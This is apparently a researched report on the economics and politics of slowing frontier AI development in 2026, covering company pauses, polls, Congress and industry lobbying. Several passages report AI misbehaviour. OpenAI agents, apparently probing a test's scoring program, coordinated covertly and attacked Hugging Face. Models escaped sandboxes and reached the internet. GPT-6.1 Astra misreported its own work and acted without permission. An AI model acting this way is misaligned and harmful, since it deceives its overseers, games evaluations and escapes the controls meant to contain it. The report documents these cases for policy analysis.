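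Anthropic's profit was under more pressure than its sales. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes this change to computing power that Anthropic rented at short notice. Anthropic also reported a much larger net loss of $104 billion over nine months, but this comes mostly from accounting changes in the value of convertible notes and does not mean that it is running out of cash. With over $107 billion in new money, Anthropic can easily afford a short delay.

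Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Companies tend to list risks broadly in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning is therefore good evidence that Anthropic considers these setbacks possible, but we can infer little from it about how large they would be.

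### A delay and a 16 percent rise

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45, according to WPXI. This added about $190 billion to the company's market value. The rise does not show that investors reward restraint, because several things other than the delay could have caused it.

MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. There were also rumours of strong November sales and reports of a coming announcement about encryption. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had postponed training a new base model by more than a month, so the delay was not entirely new.

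The shares were also very volatile. They had risen 24 percent from their low on 25 November to the close two days later, before Amodei published his essay. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) reports that they slipped the day after the essay. It suggests that investors might expect a company known for safety to fare better with regulators, but says that outsiders cannot tell what moved the price.

Even without the other news, the example's $3 billion cost would have been too small to detect in Anthropic's share price. It is about 0.2 percent of the company's value, and the shares often move by more than that within minutes. We therefore can't learn much from the price about whether the delay was slightly good or slightly bad for the company. The price does suggest that investors did not consider the six-week delay a disaster, since a feared loss of several hundred billion dollars would have been hard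 to miss.

One day's share price also cannot show how investors would react to a year-long halt, or to a delay that let a competitor take the lead. A later fall in the price would not prove that restraint had hurt the company, either. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the bank Truist in which more than half of 32 very large share offerings lost at least 50 percent at some point in their first year.

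### When restraint could pay

A serious accident could cost a company much more than a delay. If an accident would reduce the value of the leader in the example by $300 billion, about a fifth of Anthropic's value, the leader would gain from delaying alone as long as six weeks of safety work lowered the chance of the accident by more than one percentage point. If both companies delayed, a reduction of 0.2 points would be enough. The real thresholds would be lower, because the companies would have spent some of the lost revenue on running costs.

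A careful company can also suffer from another company's accident. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that slows down on its own does little to reduce this risk, so it has a financial reason to want rules that bind every developer, including competitors it doesn't trust.

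The fear of lawsuits could similarly encourage care where an accident might cost billions. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges people could sue it over harm caused by its models and that its insurance may be inadequate. But liability provides too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because no company can pay out more than it owns and nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

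A joint slowdown might raise profits for a while. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* finds that companies probably earn a decent margin on running existing models, before research costs. If every company spent less on developing successors, each could keep more of that margin. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* repeats the common complaint that rules to slow AI development would protect incumbents. Either effect would make leading companies more willing to accept limits, though customers might pay higher prices.

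The extra profit might not last through a long halt. Companies with similar models would have to compete on price while still owing money for data centres they had ordered expecting rapid growth. According to thezvi, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to improve AI, the same practice Amodei wants the law to slow. A company might accept a 90-day wait if its rivals had to wait too, but still fight a ten-year pause as a threat to its survival.

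Shortages of computing power slow companies down in any case. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that local opposition, late grid connections and construction problems can hold up data centres, and that Anthropic cannot sell computing power it doesn't have. A voluntary delay costs a company very little if the chips for a training run would have arrived late anyway. But a shortage also makes companies choose between serving customers and training new models, and it doesn't ensure that they will spend the extra time on safety. It can also make a voluntary delay look like a bigger sacrifice than it is, because outsiders rarely know when the training run could have started.

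### Signs that the incentives can be overcome

The best evidence would come from a leading company that kept to a costly delay while its competitors moved ahead. Embedded evaluators could confirm when training was originally scheduled, whether the chips were ready, and what the company did with the extra time. The company's later results would help show how many customers it lost. One example would not be conclusive, but several would let researchers compare companies that waited with companies that didn't.

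Contracts would be more informative than promises. If companies began negotiating the right to postpone chip deliveries without heavy penalties, they would be preparing for a slowdown they might choose. If insurers charged lower premiums to companies that waited, or lenders offered loans that didn't depend on releasing a new model every few months, that would suggest they saw restraint as good business.

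Anthropic could provide an early test of these incentives in January 2027. Amodei has said the company will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. An extension would be most informative if a competitor had just released a better model and Anthropic's customers were starting to leave.

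## How hard is it to persuade a government to act?

A company that would lose too much by slowing down alone might accept a delay that also binds its competitors, but usually only a government could impose one. The US government has not done so, although polls since 2023 have found that most Americans want AI to advance more slowly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which gave campaigners a dramatic example of the danger they had been warning about. Members of Congress opened inquiries and wrote bills, but by early December Congress had passed no law limiting frontier AI.

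### Five steps from a warning to a working law

Officials have to notice a danger, believe it is real, give it priority over other business, pass a law and enforce it. Persuasion can fail at any of these steps.

It is hard to convince a government that AI is dangerous because the risk is uncertain. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Nobody can prove either man right in advance, so senators who would rather wait can find experts who agree with them.

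Short terms of office make it hard for politicians to prioritize the danger. U.S. House members face voters every two years. If slowing AI research hurts the stock market, voters will notice before the next election, but few will thank a politician for preventing a catastrophe they never saw.

A law to slow AI could also cost a few companies and their investors billions of dollars, while everyone would share the benefit of a lower risk. The companies and investors therefore have a stronger reason to hire lobbyists. Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one, because opponents can stop it in either chamber of Congress or at the president's desk, while supporters need both chambers and the president.

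Describing AI as a matter of national security gets officials' attention, but it can also persuade them to speed up AI development. An official who hears that superintelligence would be as powerful as nuclear weapons may conclude that the United States needs to build it before China does.

Even after a law passes, the people who enforce it may be slow or unwilling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip export case uncovered by The New York Times. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department finally put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies in November 2026. A law to pace AI development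 would probably leave similar decisions to officials who answer to the president.

### What voters want and how much they care

In an AP-NORC poll from late September 2026, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said its speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that majorities of both parties chose "too fast", with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans giving that answer.

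This majority existed before the attack on Hugging Face. In August 2023, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to a YouGov survey of 1,001 people reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The survey questions differ too much to show whether support has since risen or fallen. But a large majority has wanted to slow AI for three years, and there is still no federal law that does so.

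The wording of a poll question makes a big difference. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes a poll in which 77 percent wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower. The alternative was to rush and risk mistakes, which few people would favor. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025) describes a poll with a harder choice, between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters still preferred careful development.

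Few of them would support a halt, though. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults CBS and YouGov surveyed in September 2026 wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. People can want both care and a lead over China as long as nobody asks them to choose, so a politician can satisfy many of them by promising safety without slowing development.

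A ban on superintelligence is more popular than a general halt. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar, a Democrat, cites a survey by the progressive think tank Data for Progress in which about 70 percent supported an immediate ban and 25 percent opposed one. This is consistent with the CBS result, because people may see superintelligence as different from the AI they use at work, and more frightening. Neither poll shows what people think of the next frontier model, which most slowdown proposals would delay.

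Support also matters less if people vote on other issues. In the NBC exit poll at the November midterms, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) says that polls before the election did not show AI ranking high among the issues that decide votes. The exit poll named the subject for voters and combined it with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills. The 56 percent could therefore include voters who dislike a local data centre but have never heard of superintelligence.

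The most politically engaged voters probably have more influence than the average voter. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to their constituents and to national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans have more influence. So a campaign might gain more by making slower AI development the top issue for a tenth of each party's voters than by raising general support from 64 to 70 percent. Neither party has won the public's trust on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither.

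### Experiments on politicians

Researchers have tested some of the five steps by sending politicians randomly assigned messages and comparing their responses. In the best-known test on AI, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021 (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some offices received a story, such as one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the organisation behind the email. All three types of message emphasised either technological competition or ethics, making six versions in total.

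Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, measured whether legislators' offices clicked on a link, or signed up for or attended a webinar on AI. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, the corresponding numbers would be 128 and 134. The gap is small, and Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work about as well as expertise. The two frames also did equally well, whatever the legislator's party.

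A campaigner can conclude that a good email gets attention even if it doesn't mention China. The experiment provides much less evidence about the later steps, because it didn't measure votes and it took place in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and when few legislators had heard from the AI industry's lobbyists.

*Which information do politicians pay attention to?* describes a similar test with more than 6,000 Danish political candidates. Each received an invitation to read a report that highlighted one of four kinds of information. Statistics and public opinion drew the most readers, at 26.9 and 26.5 percent. This is encouraging for groups that commission polls, though it is again only evidence about attention.

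Getting politicians' attention often doesn't get them to act. In a field experiment on climate policy, local politicians in six Western countries took more interest in a webinar when the invitation emphasised short-term effects, but this emphasis did not lead them to make more policy commitments. Learning what their own constituents thought did make them more likely to follow public preferences. American officials, unlike the others, reacted badly to invitations from a climate scientist, so sending AI researchers to Congress may backfire. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that narrative messages can also reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies.

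The political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring decisions. Working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he briefed about 75 legislators on real bills, as he recounts in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each legislator, so he could compare the positions legislators took on bills he had explained to them with their positions on the rest. According to the Niskanen Center, lawmakers followed their best-informed colleagues, and when those colleagues changed their minds, others did too.

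If Congress works the same way, campaigners need to convince only the few members in each party whom others consult on AI. Senator Sanders held a briefing with experts for his colleagues in September (Boston 25 News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), but Republicans are unlikely to follow his lead. They may listen more to Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety. This kind of influence could weaken if AI becomes a party issue. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states to study how a subject that at first looked bipartisan might become polarized.

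### What campaign groups report

Campaign groups have their own figures, which are harder to interpret. By December 2025, ControlAI, a group that lobbies politicians directly, counted more than 100 British parliamentarians as supporters of binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the group, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

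That is a respectable number for a small organisation, but a politician gives up little by signing a statement, and some of the signatories may have held the same view before ControlAI contacted them. Suppose a group meets 100 lawmakers and 30 of them sign its statement. If 25 of those would have signed after reading about it in a newspaper, the meetings produced five supporters, though the group would still report 30 and could do so honestly.

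Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* gives volunteer figures for the summer of 2026 from PauseAI, a confederation of groups in 17 countries. Weekly sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face attack, and reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Coxon's warning thus brought in far more volunteers than the attack did, though the attack had probably made people readier to believe him. Pull the Plug, a British group that disrupts industry events, has about 300 members. These figures measure the groups' support among the public and don't show whether any official has changed their mind.

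In early December a newer group, Irreplaceable, launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the group pays some organisers $2,000 a week and names no donors on its website, and that one sceptic called the campaign astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign posing as a popular movement. Paid campaigners can still be sincere, but the payments make the size of their protests weaker evidence of public feeling, and politicians who learn of the payments may discount the protests.

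### The Hugging Face attack and Washington's response

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. The nonprofit METR investigated it and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

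A leading company lost control of hundreds of agents and took a week to find out. It is hard to imagine a clearer warning from an incident that did so little damage. If incidents of this size are enough to make governments slow AI, the effect should have been visible by the end of the year.

Members of both parties in Congress have responded. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Altman demanding information. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes dozens of lawmakers promoting proposals and attributes much of the sudden urgency to Coxon's resignation that week. The Washington Free Beacon reports that Sanders had already demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause development, and had threatened action in the Senate if they refused.

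Most of the new bills would do little to slow research.

| Proposal | What it would do | Effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Require audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Large only if the secretary uses the power |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers keep a way to shut their systems down | Little |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have a federal agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Little |
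| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced AI until a new department sets safety rules, and ban superintelligence permanently | Very large |

Sanders and Casar introduced the last of these in late September. Its pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). That threshold is two and a half times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, so many existing models would fall below it. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and the Senate and House versions both went to committees. Unless they pass, they will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

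The House recessed in mid-September until after the elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation couldn't be rushed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition. On 14 September Trump suggested that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes him as blaming a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Vice President JD Vance said companies asking for regulation were offering a Trojan horse.

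Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. Compliance is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", so the accord probably has little effect on the pace of research. It may also have eased some of the pressure for a law, because Trump could now say he had acted.

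Governments elsewhere mostly responded with statements. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared at a United Nations gathering, in the week before the accord, that AI must stay under human control. Trump told the same gathering that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

By December, the attack and the warnings that followed had succeeded at the first step and partly at the second and third, but they had not produced a law. This is fairly good evidence that an alarming incident with little damage is not enough to get a law passed within five months, at least under a president who opposes limits. It is weaker evidence about what happens over two years, since many voters and legislators were only beginning to pay attention.

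### The votes in the next Congress

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
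| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These numbers assume that everyone votes and that every Democrat supports the bill, which is optimistic. If Trump were willing to sign it, supporters would need four Republicans, but if he vetoed it, they would need 42. Persuading him not to veto it would therefore be worth more than persuading dozens of legislators. Even then, his commerce secretary would decide whether to use the strongest power in the Frontier Act.

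Changes to the bill could also lose it votes. Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. A stronger bill with only Democratic support would pass the House but probably fail in the Senate.

As of 4 December, according to AP, legislators still had not agreed on what a law should contain or whether federal rules should override those of the states. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted a pause on advanced AI to be the Democrats' first priority, and Sanders said AI development should count as a national emergency. Nat Purser, who lobbies for mandatory audits, was more optimistic about federal rules than she had been a year earlier. Her optimism is reasonable for audits and incident reports,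 which have support in both parties and do not require Congress to agree that AI should advance more slowly.

### Industry money on both sides

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the midterms but disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light regulation, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First Action, raised $80 million to support candidates who want more oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of this, $40 million, came from Anthropic, which earned that much in just over five hours at its third-quarter rate. Companies of this size could easily spend far more if they felt threatened.

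Leading the Future won 41 of the 48 congressional races it entered, and Public First won 10 of 17, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it gave to many candidates in safe seats, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost. Two committees linked to it spent a combined $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

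Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and won, even though Public First spent $15 million for him. But when many OpenAI employees objected, Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million. Both networks then largely stayed out of the general election, and some candidates found it useful to run against the industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Bores as calling an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign".

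Industry money has more influence when voters aren't paying attention. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Industry influence has failed when an issue drew public attention and concern crossed party lines. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a measure to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight*).

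Neither of the two large networks wants a halt. NDTV Profit describes both as unabashed promoters of AI that differ over regulation. Irreplaceable's budget is at most a tenth of the two networks' combined spending. A campaign for audits can therefore draw on Anthropic's money, but nearly all the large donors will probably oppose a campaign for a long halt.

### When governments have moved suddenly

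The slow progress of 2026 may be a poor guide to how governments would act after a disaster. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, expect an "AI Chernobyl" to frighten Trump and Xi into negotiating a slowdown. They imagine an incident that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million (Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*). They think a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it, so they expect the two presidents to deal with each other directly. That would leave far fewer people to persuade, since a direct deal would not need the votes of 67 senators.

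Germany's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident is the best example of such a reversal. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's reactors. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within four days Merkel had suspended the extension and ordered the seven oldest reactors offline. By the end of June parliament had voted to close the rest by 2022, even though the accident had hurt nobody in Germany and the country's reactors were the same as before.

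But Germany was unusually well prepared to change course. It had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and an earlier government had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power. It could also buy electricity or generate it in other ways, and France gained no power over Germany by keeping its reactors. An American president who stopped AI development after a disaster would worry that China would gain power over the United States by continuing. Chernobyl is a less encouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union kept the plant's other reactors running after the accident, and the last one closed only in 2000.

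Public pressure can also get a hostile government to act, though more slowly. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* (2026) uses the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign as a model. In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That year, 59 percent of voters approved the idea in three Massachusetts districts, including places that Ronald Reagan carried. About a million people marched for it in New York in 1982. Reagan, who had entered office critical of arms control, signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles.

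The campaign's demand is a good model because it was simple and applied to both sides. An AI freeze that also covered China would answer the most common objection. However, seven years would be very slow for AI, and the United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the freeze itself. Reagan also had a willing partner in Mikhail Gorbachev, so the campaign deserves only part of the credit.

The Harrises, like the supporters of an off switch, want Washington to prepare enforcement tools before such a change of mind. Even then, a disaster would give officials a clear reason to slow down only if they blamed the technology, not just weak security or a foreign enemy.

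### Tests in 2027

The new Congress will be a better test than the autumn of 2026 was, because it will have more time and friendlier leaders. A recorded vote on a binding limit, such as a waiting period or a cap on training compute, would be most informative. If at least four Republican senators supported the limit, whether it became law would depend mostly on Trump. But if Democrats who campaigned against the AI industry voted it down, Trump would not be the only obstacle.

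Campaigners could also measure their influence at little cost. A group that plans to brief 200 undecided House offices could choose 100 of them at random to brief first, then use the public lists of co-sponsors to count how many offices in each half co-sponsor a bill within two months. A difference of 15 offices would be much better evidence of influence than any list of supporters. If there were no difference, the group could save a lot of money on further briefings.

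Pollsters could ask people to choose between a slowdown and things they value, such as a lead over China or a larger pension fund, and to rank AI against issues such as prices and healthcare. If people still supported a slowdown when asked this way, the result would be more useful to a nervous politician than another survey in which two thirds say AI is moving too fast.

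## What companies can slow on their own

The head of a frontier AI company could almost certainly delay the company's own work by six weeks without a vote in Congress. But supporters of a slowdown mostly care about when the world's most capable models arrive, and a single company has much less influence over that.

Suppose the leading company is *g* weeks ahead of its closest rival and delays its next model by *d* weeks. If the rival carries on as before, the world reaches that level of capability late by whichever number is smaller:

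delay to the frontier = min(*d*, *g*)

A six-week delay by a company with a four-week lead holds back the frontier by only four weeks, because a rival catches up by then. The same delay by a company in second place doesn't hold back the frontier, though it may prevent an accident with that company's own model. The real effect could be larger if rivals depend on copying the leader, or smaller if they speed up to take advantage of the delay.

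Anthropic ran into this limit in 2022, when it had about 50 employees. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company finished training its first Claude model that summer, but Amodei held it back for more safety testing, partly because he didn't want to start a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei later said he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". His decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars and delayed the race by about three months at most.

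### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

The two companies slowed different parts of their work, and each measure left a good deal of research running.

| Measure | Dates | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training and other research |
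| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run | Until 28 August | One very large reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs to test safeguards |
| OpenAI's second training pause | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | The release | Work on later models from the same base |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November to January at the earliest | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research |
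| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days for each new frontier model | Use of the new model to improve its successors | Research with older models |

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely.

OpenAI's restrictions began immediately after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had critical cyber capabilities, meaning roughly that it could break into well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber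 capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. By 1 September, OpenAI had restarted the largest run but was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

The second pause began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and has barred internet access during frontier training. The pause was apparently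 long enough to fix several flaws, but it made little difference to the world's progress in AI.

Shelving a model does little to slow research if the company can reuse most of the work. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also tended to press ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman described the decision as normal, saying users would not have liked the model. OpenAI kept the base model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

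Anthropic said no incident prompted its delay. According to Lotz, Amodei mainly wanted time to protect the company's model weights and improve alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. These transfers could slow Anthropic's research for longer than the delay, unless it hires replacements or moves people back in January.

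Anthropic has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard. Postponing internal use probably slows recursive self-improvement more than pausing releases does.

### Six weeks at double speed

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. The six-week delay is fairly small compared with this acceleration, even if it stops all progress while it lasts.

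| Current speed, compared with the old one | Progress in a year with a six-week stop, in weeks at the old speed | Weeks of stopping needed to get back to the old yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 60 | 12 |
| 2 times | 92 | 26 |
| 3 times | 138 | 35 |

At METR's central estimate, which is that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, the company could stop for six weeks and still make 77 percent more progress in a year than it used to. The actual delay slows progress less than a full stop would, because smaller-scale research continues. But six weeks at double speed produce as much progress as 12 weeks did before, so the same delay holds back more capability than it would have a year earlier.

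These figures could be quite inaccurate. METR warns that its index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding.

The 14-day wait would cost Anthropic even less time. METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. Without any help from AI, then, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old speed instead of twice. Losing all that help for 14 days would set it back by 5.6 days at its current speed:

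14 × (2 − 1.2) ÷ 2 = 5.6

But researchers can keep using older models during the wait. If the newest model supplied a quarter of AI's contribution (an invented figure), each wait would set research back by only 1.4 days. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that rate it would finish nine a year, and waiting on all of them would set its research back by less than two weeks a year.

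The wait may be more useful for testing. Before GPT-6.1 Astra's release, OpenAI's testers found that the model was deceptive, and two weeks might be enough to find a similar problem before a model starts writing code for its successor. But Anthropic applies the wait to models that "advance the frontier", and because the rule is voluntary, the company decides which models do.

### What rivals released meanwhile

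OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, less than two weeks before Anthropic announced its delay. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) compares the leading models using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
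| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |

Anthropic therefore had the strongest public model on this index, but not by much. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the new Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. Sol matches September's GPT-6 Astra on the index and costs about a sixth as much per task ($1.01 against $6.24). A company that stops improving its models for two months can expect rivals to offer similar ones for much less.

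The delay cannot have affected these models, which were already on sale. Its effect will appear only when the model Anthropic had planned to start training in November comes out late. If OpenAI or Google is then less than six weeks behind, the frontier will slip by less than six weeks. Anthropic's unreleased models might give it a longer lead than the public scores suggest, in which case the frontier would slip by the full length of the delay.

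OpenAI says its September pause also hurt its competitive position. Between the launches of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon overtook the older Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, and Fable 5.2 beat it on some coding tests. An 11-day pause can explain only a small part of that, but these gains show how little time a leading company has before a competitor catches up.

### Promises that a company can withdraw

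A company can cancel a pause as easily as it can order one. It can also withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition makes some sense, since a company without a lead can do almost nothing to slow the frontier. But the promise now lapses when the race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to skip precautions. The condition also doesn't account for the main thing a trailing company can achieve by pausing, which is to avoid causing a disaster itself.

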